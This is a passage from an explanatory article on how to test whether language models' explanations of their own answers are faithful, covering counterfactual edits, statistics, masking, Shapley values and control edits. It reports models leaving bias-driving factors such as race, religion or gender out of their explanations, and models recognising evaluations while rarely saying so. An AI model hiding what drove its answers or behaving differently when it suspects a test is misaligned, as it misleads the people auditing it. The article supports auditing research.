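| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 (0.49 to 1.00) | not tested |

The less capable models score higher, the opposite of the trend Siegel and colleagues found, but the intervals overlap too much to establish a ranking. The questions also differ. On an ambiguous question about race or gender, a plausible explanation can easily fail to match what actually influenced the answer. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored 0.95 on the five social questions that had a clear answer.

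The individual effects are more informative than the averages. One question describes a Black man fidgeting with his pockets and a White woman asking about prices, and asks who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o usually declined to answer and chose the person asking about prices in only 8% of runs. When the rewrite removed race and gender, it chose that person in 95% of runs. Its explanations never cited race or gender as a reason for declining. Matton and colleagues attribute this pattern to safety training and found it more often in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5, whose explanations more often hid a social bias. So GPT-3.5's higher average score doesn't mean its omissions are less harmful.

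In one medical question, a young woman with anorexia has collapsed at cheerleading practice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually recommended cognitive-behavioral therapy, but it switched to in-patient psychiatric care when the rewrite left out that she was "alert and oriented". This detail had the largest effect of any concept (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

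### How many reruns a grader needs

A model that answers differently from run to run will show some shift even if the edit has no effect. If an answer's share is *p*₁ in *n* runs of the original and *p*₂ in *n* runs of the rewrite, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

In the nurse example, candidate A's share rose from 0.26 to 0.70 with 100 runs of each version. The standard error of the difference is 0.063, so the shift of 0.44 is about seven standard errors, far too large to be chance. With only 10 runs of each, the same shift would be 2.2 standard errors.

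Detecting smaller shifts takes many more runs. With 50 runs of each version and answers near an even split, the standard error of the shift is 0.10, so a shift must be about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. To detect a true shift of size *d* four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level, a grader needs about 3.92/*d*² runs of each version. That is about 100 runs for a shift of 20 points, 390 for 10 points and 1,570 for 5 points.

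Another problem with KL divergence is that chance can only push it above zero. Even if an edit has no effect, the divergence calculated from the raw counts will average about (*k* − 1)/*n*, where *k* is the number of answers the model regularly gives and *n* is the number of runs. With three answers and 50 runs, this is 0.04. The divergence is also infinite if an answer appears after the edit but never appeared before it.

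Reading the probabilities from the model avoids reruns, but not every provider reveals them. If the model reasons before it answers, the probabilities also depend on the reasoning it wrote in that run. For free-text answers, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) converts repeated outputs to numerical representations of their meaning, then tests whether the edit shifted them by more than the model's normal variation.

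### Pooling across questions

Matton and colleagues reduce the noise by estimating the effects for all the questions together with a Bayesian hierarchical model. They assume that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. The model shrinks every estimate toward zero, strongly in categories where most effects are small and weakly in categories where large effects are common.

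This assumption is reasonable if, say, gender affects many of a model's hiring decisions. It can mislead when a category mixes concepts that the model treats differently. For the social questions, the researchers merged 40 categories into three: behavior, context and identity. Race and wealth both count as identity, so if a model responds to race but not to wealth, pooling will tend to understate the effect of race and leave more noise in the estimate for wealth.

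A second hierarchical model pools the faithfulness scores, on the assumption that a model is about equally faithful on similar questions. Rescaling the effects within each question before this step discards their absolute size. One question asks who is productive, a wheelchair user typing on a laptop or a jogger writing in a notebook. GPT-4o's explanations always cited only the activities, and they scored 0.80. But rewriting the question to change any one of the three concepts hardly altered GPT-4o's answers (the effects were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03). A high score is almost no evidence of faithfulness when every effect is this small, so a grader should check that at least one concept has a clear effect before calculating the correlation.

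In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) instead collected one answer for each version of hundreds or thousands of job, loan and university applications, and tested whether decisions flipped more often in one direction than the other. They reported a concept as a hidden bias if this imbalance was statistically significant and the reasoning cited the concept in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application stated a minority religion, and cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases.

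This design can detect small average effects, but it can't show which decisions the concept changed. The reported effect and significance level imply that about 350 of the 2,500 loan decisions flipped, roughly 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against it. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, up to 260 could be due to chance, leaving about 90 that religion caused. An honest model that cited religion only when it changed the decision would then cite it in about 26% of the flipped cases, which is below the 30% limit. The measured 12.4% is lower still, so the model may be omitting religion's influence, but falling below the limit isn't enough to establish that.

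### Whether one concept can change alone

Measuring the causal concept effect requires a rewrite that changes one concept while everything else stays fixed. Changing the candidates' genders in the nurse example nearly meets this requirement, since only a few words differ. In other questions the concepts overlap. For example, a patient's reason for visiting the hospital may be the symptoms, so no rewrite can change one without the other. Matton and colleagues checked 15 questions from each task and found overlapping concepts in two of the social questions and two of the medical ones.

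Removing a concept may also fail to remove the information. In the anorexia question, all of Claude's explanations cited the eating disorder, but deleting the diagnosis had an effect of only 0.04. In the edited question, the patient still denied being underweight, called herself "a fatty" and refused meals, so the model could probably infer the diagnosis. The low effect therefore doesn't show that the explanations were wrong to cite it. Replacing a concept with another value causes less trouble, because the new value is stated outright. But the medical experiment used only removals, since the researchers couldn't judge what a changed clinical value would imply. Its low scores may partly reflect failed removals.

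Even a clean edit requires deciding what to hold fixed. Suppose a grader raises an applicant's income on a loan form that also lists debts and the ratio of debt to income. Leaving the ratio unchanged makes the form inconsistent, but updating it changes a second feature, which may be the one the model uses. Matton and colleagues hold the other concepts fixed because they expect an explanation to cite what influenced the answer directly. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations, passes each change through a structural causal model, a set of equations specifying which concepts affect which others. The first approach measures a direct effect and the second also includes indirect effects, and the explanation "because of the income" could refer to either.

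### Relying on another model to write and judge the edits

These methods also depend on the auxiliary model. Matton and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4o's rewrites for each task by hand and found errors in 6% of the social rewrites and 10% of the medical ones. With samples this small, the true rates could be as high as about 16% and 21%. In the question about buying drugs, GPT-4o was supposed to change only the people's races but also changed their genders, so the researchers renamed the concept to cover both. GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, so it wrote the edits for its own questions and judged its own explanations.

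The wording of an edit can change the result even when the edit is correct. Arcuschin and colleagues signaled gender in six ways, including pronouns, first names and phrases such as "male Director". Four of these versions showed an unmentioned preference for women of 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4. Their pipeline discarded the other two because the model's reasoning cited gender too often. A grader who tried only one version could have found an unmentioned preference or missed it, depending on the version.

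*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction for unwanted changes made during rewriting. The study examined reward models, which score the answers of other models, and found that a rewriter asked to change only the sentiment of a text also corrected its typos. Comparing the original with the rewrite then mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of better spelling. The proposed method rewrites the text a second time to restore the original sentiment, then compares the two rewrites. Both have corrected spelling, so its effect cancels out.

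A grader of self-explanations could do the same by changing a candidate's gender and then changing it back. The correction is exact if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect adds to that of the concept. The second condition is doubtful for yes-or-no decisions, where better spelling might tip a borderline application but make no difference to a strong one. Rewriting twice also doesn't help when the edit produces an unlikely input, such as the loan application in Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment in which an applicant named Miguel Garcia had a Hindu affiliation.

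## Keeping edited inputs close to what the model was trained on

A loan application from a Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation is unlikely, but a model can still process it normally. Deleting or masking words often produces stranger text, such as a sentence without a verb or a form with "[MASK]" where the income should be. If the model was not trained on such text, its output may change because the input is strange rather than because the missing word mattered. Researchers call this difference between edited and training inputs distribution shift.

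*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the problem can be in image recognition. A network that labeled 76.68% of photographs correctly fell to 0.5% accuracy when the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average color. A new network trained from scratch on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to label most of the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

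### What a model does with a gap it has never seen

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument incomplete. They say there is no ambiguity about why a single trained model's confidence fell. The grader replaced some features, and that changed the prediction. A model that better handled the gap between edited inputs and training data would be a different model with different training.

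Their own objection is that people expect a word's importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data. On unfamiliar inputs, the output also depends on the model's prior (the tendencies built into it before it sees any data) and on the random numbers that training started from.

Their example is a model that learns from a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the grader replaces it with a mask. Since each input is one word long, every edited input is just the mask. The model never saw a mask by itself in training, so it can't have learned its output for that input from the data.

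Suppose two such models differ only in their random starting weights, and both rate "delightful" as positive with probability 0.95. Given the mask alone, the first model's probability is 0.90 and the second's is 0.30. The importance of "delightful" is then 0.05 in the first model and 0.65 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. A grader would give the explanation "because the word is delightful" a low mark for the first model and a high mark for the second.

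Hase and colleagues propose training models on inputs with missing words, a method they call Counterfactual Training. They add a second copy of each training example, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on inputs with missing words.

Counterfactual Training also changed the importance scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues searched at random for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Removing them lowered confidence by 55.78 points in ordinary models but only 31.62 in models with Counterfactual Training. They conclude that unfamiliar gaps make it easier to find deletions that push confidence to an extreme. The additional training may also explain some of the difference by changing which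 words the models relied on.

### Retraining without the feature

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which deletes the supposedly important features from every training and test example, then trains a new model on what is left. If the new model is much less accurate, the deleted features were informative. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting because separate runs give slightly different models.

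A drawback of ROAR, which Hooker et al. acknowledge, is that it retrains the model and so measures a different one. Suppose a lender's model uses income, and a grader retrains it on applications without income. The new model may learn to use job titles and do equally well. That would show the lender could manage without income, but the original model's explanation, "I used the income", would still be true.

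The ROAR paper's own test on artificial data has this problem. It used 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the other 12 as most important. Removing those 12 without retraining quickly lowered accuracy, but with retraining, accuracy didn't fall until the informative four were removed. The paper presents this as a success for ROAR because it exposed a bad ranking. But all 16 features shared the same random noise, and a model can use the 12 to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model probably did use them. If so, an explanation that cited them would have been faithful, and ROAR would have marked it wrong.

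ROAR also grades a whole set of explanations at once, so it can't be used to check a single explanation, such as why a model refused one applicant. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores.

### Training the model to expect masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid repeated retraining by training the model on masked text in advance. While adapting RoBERTa, a small language model, to a classification task, they leave half of each training batch intact. In the other half, they mask a random share of each text, from none to all of it.

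They then check whether the model can handle masks. When every word is masked, the model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common answer. Models with ordinary training did worse than this baseline, while models trained with masks matched it. In a statistical test of the network's internal values, masked inputs also looked consistently similar to the training data only after training with masks. Passing this test doesn't prove that an input is similar to the training data, because the test can only detect inputs that differ from it.

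On average across 16 datasets, this training didn't reduce accuracy on normal text, though it took about twice as many passes through the data. But it changes the model under test. A developer who deploys the mask-trained model can grade its explanations directly, but if the deployed model had ordinary training, grades from a mask-trained copy may not apply to it.

The method also relies on models trained to fill in masked words, while chat assistants are trained to predict the next word. For assistants, Madsen and colleagues suggest a prompt explaining that the text may contain redactions marked "[REDACTED]". *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) uses such a prompt and also lets the model answer "unknown", so that it doesn't have to guess when too much is missing.

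A prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the mark as neutral. In a loan application, "[REDACTED]" beside the income may suggest that the applicant is hiding something.

### Filling the gap with likely text

A grader can also fill the gap with words that another model predicts for that position. The result usually reads naturally, but the new words also carry information. If the grader deletes an income of $90,000 from a surgeon's application, the other model may fill in $95,000. The lender's decision then stays the same, and the income appears not to matter.

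Natural-looking text may still be unfamiliar to the model under test. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about images, where a generated patch can look right to people and still fall outside the training distribution. In Hase and colleagues' comparison of five ways to remove words, using a mask or hiding the words from the model's attention worked best, and averaging over likely replacements often gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity, because a likely replacement can also change the meaning and therefore the correct answer.

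Qiu and colleagues keep the strange inputs but give them less weight. They score each edited image's familiarity from 0 (no more familiar than a fully gray image) to 1 (at least as familiar as the original), then multiply the model's confidence by that score. A confidence of 0.9 on an image scored 0.3 would count as 0.27. Calculating the score requires the network's internal values and training data, which providers of commercial language models rarely share.

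Another option is to avoid artificial edits by comparing real cases from a dataset that differ in only a few features, as Mayne and colleagues do.

For a large model that a grader can reach only through an interface, the choices are narrower:

| Remedy | Price | Usable through an interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the feature | Measures a different model | No |
| Train with masks | Changes the model under test | No |
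| Explain the redactions in the prompt | The mark may carry a meaning of its own | Yes |
| Fill the gap with likely text | The filling may restore the information or add to it | Yes |
| Compare real cases | Close matches may not exist, and several features may differ | Yes, with a suitable dataset |

### What should replace a dropped feature

The surgeon's income raises the question of whether a grader that drops a feature should replace it with a value that agrees with the remaining features. Statisticians have argued about this for years.

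*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example. A model has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and its output is *x*₁. In the data, *x*₂ always equals *x*₁, and each value occurs half the time. For instance, *x*₁ could record whether an applicant has a job and *x*₂ whether the applicant has a payslip.

Take an applicant with both, so the output is 1. The average output is 1/2, and the grader wants to divide the difference of 1/2 between the two inputs. There are two common ways to replace a dropped input:

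- **Conditional replacement** draws values only from cases that match the inputs the grader kept.
- **Independent replacement** draws values from all cases, whatever the grader kept.

The two replacement methods give different results when the grader keeps the payslip and drops the job. Under conditional replacement, everyone with a payslip has a job, so the average output is 1. Under independent replacement, half of the replacements have no job, so the average output is 1/2. The last two rows of the table give each input's Shapley value, the measure used in the example of Alice's bank.

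| What the grader keeps | Average output, conditional | Average output, independent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Job only | 1 | 1 |
| Payslip only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for the job** | **1/4** | **1/2** |
| **Credit for the payslip** | **1/4** | **0** |

Conditional replacement gives half the credit to the payslip, which the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues therefore favor independent replacement. They argue that the question is what happens when someone sets an input to a value, and that setting one input of a program doesn't change the others, even if the inputs always occur together in the world.

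But independent replacement gives the model applicants with a payslip but no job, or a job but no payslip, and the data contain neither. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of someone under 16 with a driving license. Some researchers prefer conditional replacement for this reason. Others propose choosing by purpose, using independent replacement to be "true to the model" and conditional replacement to be "true to the data".

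Rozenfeld agrees with Janzing and colleagues. He shows that when two features are correlated, conditional replacement averages two results, one that assumes the first feature causes the second and one that assumes the reverse. Conditional replacement therefore treats correlation as causation. He considers impossible inputs a practical problem that graders can often reduce.

It can be a serious one. In *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024), Rozenfeld studies a model with a number *x*₁ and a flag *x*₂ that is 1 when *x*₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. One version of his model outputs *x*₁ when *x*₁ is negative and 2*x*₁ when it is positive. Several programs can do this and differ only on impossible inputs, where the flag contradicts the number. If *x*₁ follows a standard normal distribution, his formulas give these credits for the flag when *x*₁ = −2:

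| How the program handles impossible inputs | Credit for the flag |
|---|---|
| Continues each straight line | +0.30 |
| Holds the output constant | −0.90 |
| Ignores the flag and uses only the number | 0 |

All three programs give the same output for every input that can occur, but they compute it differently, and only the last one ignores the flag. Impossible inputs can therefore reveal differences in process that possible inputs can't. They are less useful for dividing credit among features, because the sign of a feature's credit can then depend on how the program behaves in cases that never occur.

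Rozenfeld proposes drawing replacements only from cases where the combination is possible. He applies this to French car insurance, where drivers aged 18 to 23 tend to have a claims score near 100 because scores take time to move away from the starting value, while most drivers over 35 have scores near 50. To explain a prediction, he compares the driver only with others of the same age. This comparison cannot show the effect of age itself, so he also has to assume that age influences the claims score and not the reverse.

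The choice also affects how a grader should read a result from filled-in text. A language model that fills a gap to match its surroundings is doing conditional replacement. If a grader deletes the job from the application and the language model infers it from the payslip and writes it back in, the lender's output won't change, and the only feature the lender used will seem irrelevant. To test the explanation "I approved this because the applicant has a job", the grader should write in that the applicant has no job, even if this makes the application look odd.

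### Control edits

A grader who can't avoid odd inputs can make a control edit, which is a similar edit that leaves the tested content alone, and measure how much it changes the output. The control edit works like a placebo in a drug trial.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What*, show why an edit's effect needs to be compared with that of a harmless rewording. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions and swapped the patient's gender, which changed 14.9% of the answers. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without that comparison, the gender swap would have suggested that the model was sensitive to gender.

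The control should change about as much text as the real edit. When Yang and colleagues asked a small Llama model whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of the answers, while paraphrases that changed 60% altered 14%. They therefore match the share of text changed in the control to that in the real edit, to within half a percentage point where possible.

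With this control, they repeated an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect larger than that of paraphrasing, and all five involved colorful language and the smaller of two models. Rerunning the original question would have been an inadequate control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than reruns of the same text, but 12 of those showed no more change than paraphrasing did.

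A strict control might also hide real effects, so they tested it on a question whose answer depends on gender. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than under paraphrasing.

The grader corrects an effect by subtracting the control edit's flip rate from the real edit's. Suppose deleting a word changes 30% of a model's answers, and deleting an unimportant word of similar length changes 18%. The corrected effect is 30 − 18 = 12 percentage points. With 500 questions for each edit, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 17 points. With 100 questions, it runs from about 0 to 24, so the effect is barely distinguishable from zero.

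The correction also changes how the grader should mark explanations. If the control rate carries over to the real edit, only about 12 of every 30 changed answers, or 40%, depended on the word's content. As with planted cues, an honest explanation would include the word only in those cases, and the grader can't tell from the subtraction which cases they are.

The control should also be about as odd as the real edit. A paraphrase reads normally, so it works as a control for a gender swap but not for a mask. If the real edit puts "[REDACTED]" over the income, a better control puts it over something irrelevant, such as the application number. Madsen and colleagues use a version of this control when they compare masking the supposedly important words with masking the same number of random words. Random words may matter too, so the comparison shows only whether the chosen words matter more than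 average.

Control edits have two main weaknesses. First, a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, especially in medical text, which makes the control rate too high and the corrected effect too small. An effect may therefore exist even if it doesn't exceed the control. Second, Yang and colleagues' most sensitive measures need the model's answer probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. These probabilities matter most when effects are small. When Yang and colleagues changed biographies from male to female, Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" fell by about half a unit, but the flip rate was only 0.7 points higher than under paraphrasing. They could detect such a small difference in flips because they had 4,472 biographies.

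### When behavior on odd inputs counts

Hase and colleagues' point about a single trained model can also be used to defend odd edits, because the model's output on a strange input is still part of its behavior. Whether this defense works depends on the claim in the explanation.

Deleting an input can test a claim about the deletion itself. In the earlier loan example, deleting the income lowered the chance of approval from 0.82 to 0.31. If the model had said, "I would probably have refused this application if the income line had been blank", this result would confirm the claim, whether the model refused because it lacked information or because it handles blank lines badly. Real applicants leave lines blank, so the claim may also be useful.

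The defense also works for some claims about process. If changing only the payslip ever changes the output, and random variation isn't the reason, then the model reads the payslip. This holds even if the edited payslip could never occur with the rest of the input.

The defense fails for "I approved this because the income was high", since the blank line may have caused part of the drop. Replacing the high income with a low one tests this claim better. The defense also fails when a grader ranks features by importance, because some deletions may make the input more unusual than others. Deleting a verb can make a sentence unreadable while deleting an adjective leaves it intact, so the verb may score higher even if the model relies more on the adjective.

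### Whether artificial edits make models suspect a test

An odd input could also affect the output by making the model suspect that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small open models to judge whether prompts came from an evaluation or from real use. Test-like formatting or details that looked made up accounted for over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, compared with about 60% for models of around 12 billion. The researchers acknowledge that these reasons may not be faithful. The models also considered the question only because they were asked to.

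Models recognize a test much more easily when they see the versions together. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), models described 89% of openly contrasting sets of profiles as fairness or bias tests. The rate was also 89% when the profiles differed only in something irrelevant, so the models were probably reacting to the layout. The rate was 0% when models saw one profile at a time. This is another reason to run the original and the edited input in separate sessions.

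There is less evidence that suspicion changes the results. When Gema and colleagues excluded responses that showed signs of suspicion, the difference between cues in the user's message and cues from a tool hardly changed, shrinking by no more than 0.2 percentage points for any model.

But models that suspect a test or an edit don't always mention it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models continuing an altered conversation mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time, even though some could identify it when asked. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Excluding responses that mention a test may therefore leave in most of the responses where the model suspected one.

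These studies examined whole prompts, planted cues and altered conversations, and a model may be less likely to detect that a single masked word is artificial. A control edit that looks equally artificial still offers some protection, because the effect of detection should be about the same for both edits and largely cancel out when the grader subtracts one flip rate from the other.

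## Handling redundant features and features that act together

A control edit helps a grader separate a word's effect from the effect of odd-looking text, but it doesn't help when two features are redundant. Removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there, so neither seems to matter. When features work only in combination, removing any one of them eliminates their joint effect, so each seems to account for the whole output. Editing one feature at a time causes both errors.

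### One applicant, two recommendations

Suppose a model decides whether to shortlist a job applicant who has two recommendations, A and B. Under an OR rule, either recommendation is enough, while an AND rule requires both. Let *v* be the model's output when the application contains only the listed recommendations, where 1 means shortlisted and 0 means rejected.

| Recommendations in the application | *v* under OR | *v* under AND |
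|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The applicant has both recommendations, so the grader starts from the last row. Under OR, deleting either one alone changes nothing, but deleting both flips the answer. Under AND, deleting either one lowers the output by 1. The two single effects therefore add up to 0 under OR and 2 under AND, although in both cases the recommendations together raise the output by 1.

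The Shapley value, which earlier divided the credit for Alice's loan refusal, always adds up to the right total. It averages a feature's effect over every order of adding the features. Here there are two orders, so the value for A is:

φ(A) = ½ [*v*(A) − *v*(none)] + ½ [*v*(AB) − *v*(B)]

- **OR:** ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½
- **AND:** ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½

B also gets one half under each rule, even though losing one recommendation changes the outcome under AND but not under OR. In practice, too, features with similar scores often act differently. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) labeled features in eight tabular datasets by how they acted, for example alone, redundantly or only with others. Among pairs of features with nearly identical Shapley-based scores, 45% to 57% had different labels.

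The pairwise interaction does distinguish the two rules. It is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent:

*I*(A, B) = *v*(AB) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(none)

- **OR:** 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1
- **AND:** 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1

A negative interaction usually means that the features overlap, and a positive one means that each strengthens the other. But Oh points out that a negative interaction can also mean that one feature blocks another. Suppose the grader replaces a recommendation with one that is equally likely to be good or bad, instead of deleting it. Under OR, two good recommendations overlap because either is enough, and their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + ¾ = −¼. Under AND, a bad B blocks a good A because the output is 0 whatever A is, and their interaction is also 0 − 0 − ½ + ¼ = −¼.

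To tell the OR and AND cases apart, Oh also checks how the other features affect the applicant's chances without A. A good B raises the OR applicant's chances above average, while a bad B lowers the AND applicant's chances below average. In tests on functions with known rules, interaction values alone never distinguished these cases, but the additional check identified them about three-quarters of the time.

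The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose a candidate starts with even odds of being shortlisted, and each of two recommendations adds 2 to the log-odds. On the log-odds scale, their interaction is zero. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with one recommendation and to 0.98 with both, so the interaction on that scale is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The recommendations look partly redundant only because the probability is close to its ceiling.

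### Grading "because of recommendation A"

Suppose the model explains, "I shortlisted this applicant because of recommendation A." The grade depends on the measure and the rule:

| Measure | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A | No effect, so the explanation fails | Full effect, so it passes, but B has the same effect and is missing |
| Keep only A | Still shortlisted, so it passes | Rejected, so it fails |
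| Shapley value | Names half of the credit | Names half of the credit |
| Interaction | −1: omits that B could replace A | +1: omits that A needed B |

Under each rule, deleting A (the idea behind comprehensiveness scores) and keeping only A (the idea behind sufficiency scores) lead to opposite conclusions about whether A mattered. Under OR, an explanation that mentioned neither recommendation would perfectly match the results of deleting one at a time, even though the applicant would have been rejected with no recommendations. A complete explanation would be "either one was enough" under OR and "I needed both" under AND.

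Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested whether models can make this distinction about their own answers. They gave ten models that accept text and images two inputs at once, and asked the models what they would have answered from each input alone. Then they ran the models on each input alone.

The models often claimed that one input was enough when it wasn't. When they identified a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster, neither input alone reproduced the joint answer in 38% of cases, but the models' statements implied this in only 14.3%. On a network-flow problem presented as both text and an image, the models implied that either version was enough in 88.3% of cases, but this was true in only 54.6%. On a small set of driving questions, they made the opposite error. They implied that either set of camera views was enough in 41.3% of cases,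 but this was true in 59.3%. These are overall rates, so they don't show how many individual explanations were wrong. The statements and the test answers also came from different prompts, which may explain part of the gaps.

### How philosophers handle redundant causes

Deleting one feature at a time applies the but-for test, which the philosopher David Lewis formalized in 1973 as a definition of causal dependence. In the standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the breaking depends on neither throw. This is called overdetermination, and the OR rule has the same structure.

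In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. Only her throw caused the break, but whether the bottle breaks doesn't depend on it. A hiring model can behave the same way if it reads A and shortlists the applicant without reading B.

Lewis recognized that a cause need not pass the simple test, so he also counted an event as a cause if a chain links it to the effect, with each event in the chain depending on the one before. This works if Billy throws only when he sees that Suzy hasn't. Once Suzy's rock is in the air and Billy has stayed put, the breaking depends on her rock's flight, which depends on her throw. The chain doesn't help if both rocks are already in the air. It can also count an event as a cause when it isn't one. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recounts an example in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives.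 The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking on the boulder, but few people would say the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a different repair. They test whether an event C caused an event E by holding some other facts fixed and then removing C. C is a cause if E disappears under at least one permitted choice of fixed facts. In the preemption case, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. The bottle then survives if we remove Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. Removing Billy's throw makes no difference, so his was not.

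When the rocks hit together, whether each throw is a cause depends on the version of the definition. In earlier versions, we can test Suzy's throw while supposing that Billy didn't throw. Her throw then makes the difference, so it is a cause, and so is Billy's by the same reasoning. Halpern's later version holds facts fixed only as they actually were, so neither throw is a cause on its own. The two throws together are one cause, and each is part of it. The definition also excludes unnecessary details, such as the color of Suzy's shirt, from a cause.

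A grader can apply this repair to the OR rule by editing the input, either deleting A from an application that already lacks B or deleting both. Preemption is harder because the grader must hold fixed the fact that the model never read B, and that fact isn't in the input.

### Missed causes in neural networks

Mueller argues that research on the internals of neural networks has inherited these problems. Researchers often disable one component at a time and keep those whose removal changes the output. But if two neurons can each push a third neuron close to its maximum, disabling either one barely matters, and the search may miss both. For example, a neuron that responds to geography and one that responds to politics might both help a model predict the name of a country.

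Preemption also occurs in language models. Some attention heads, components that move information between words, take over when another head is disabled. Mueller expects a search that tests one component at a time to find the head that normally acts but miss its backup. If the backup fully made up for the loss, though, the search would miss both heads.

He recommends testing combinations of components, and also switching on components that are inactive. In the job applicant example, switching a component on corresponds to adding A to an application with no recommendations. Under OR, this reveals an effect that deleting A from the full application would miss. Under AND, adding A does nothing, while deleting it has the full effect. A grader should therefore test both adding and deleting features.

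Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination among the components of a large language model. Several components usually add to an effect, so removing one still produces a measurable drop. But he warned that researchers often discard components whose effect falls below some threshold, and so can miss a partly redundant cause.

### Two programs that no edit can separate

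Suppose two hiring programs follow the OR rule. The first reads both recommendations and shortlists the applicant if there is at least one. The second checks for A, shortlists the applicant if it finds it, and reads B only if A is missing. Given an application with both recommendations, each program outputs the explanation "I relied on A and did not use B." This is true only of the second program.

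As with the two banks that might have refused Alice, the outputs are the same for every possible application, so a grader who can only edit applications can't tell which explanation is true. Shapley values and interactions don't help either, because they are calculated from the same four outputs.

Cognitive scientists have long known about this limit. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes David Marr's remark that there are often "several possible algorithms for carrying out the same process". *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the point to documents. If two passages state the same fact, hiding either or both can't show which one the model used.

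We can tell the programs apart by intervening inside them, freezing whatever each recorded about B during the original run and then deleting A. The thorough program still shortlists the applicant because it has a record of B, but the quick program has none and rejects the applicant. This is the Halpern–Pearl test with what the program read held fixed.

The experiment is harder in a language model, which processes every word of its input. "I did not use B" must then mean that nothing the model computed from B affected the answer, and information about B may be stored in many places. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". He found 15 internal features that responded strongly to particular names, but with all 15 disabled at once, the model was still correct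 on 98% of prompts. The features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the model's internal state, so the same information could have been stored elsewhere. Disabling a few internal features is therefore not enough to show that a model didn't use part of its input.

### When input and output are enough

Many uses of explanations don't require telling the two programs apart. Someone who wants to predict the next decision can use either program as a model of the other. An auditor checking whether women and men with the same qualifications get different decisions will reach the same conclusion about both programs. Javadov and colleagues take this position and make no claim about internal computation.

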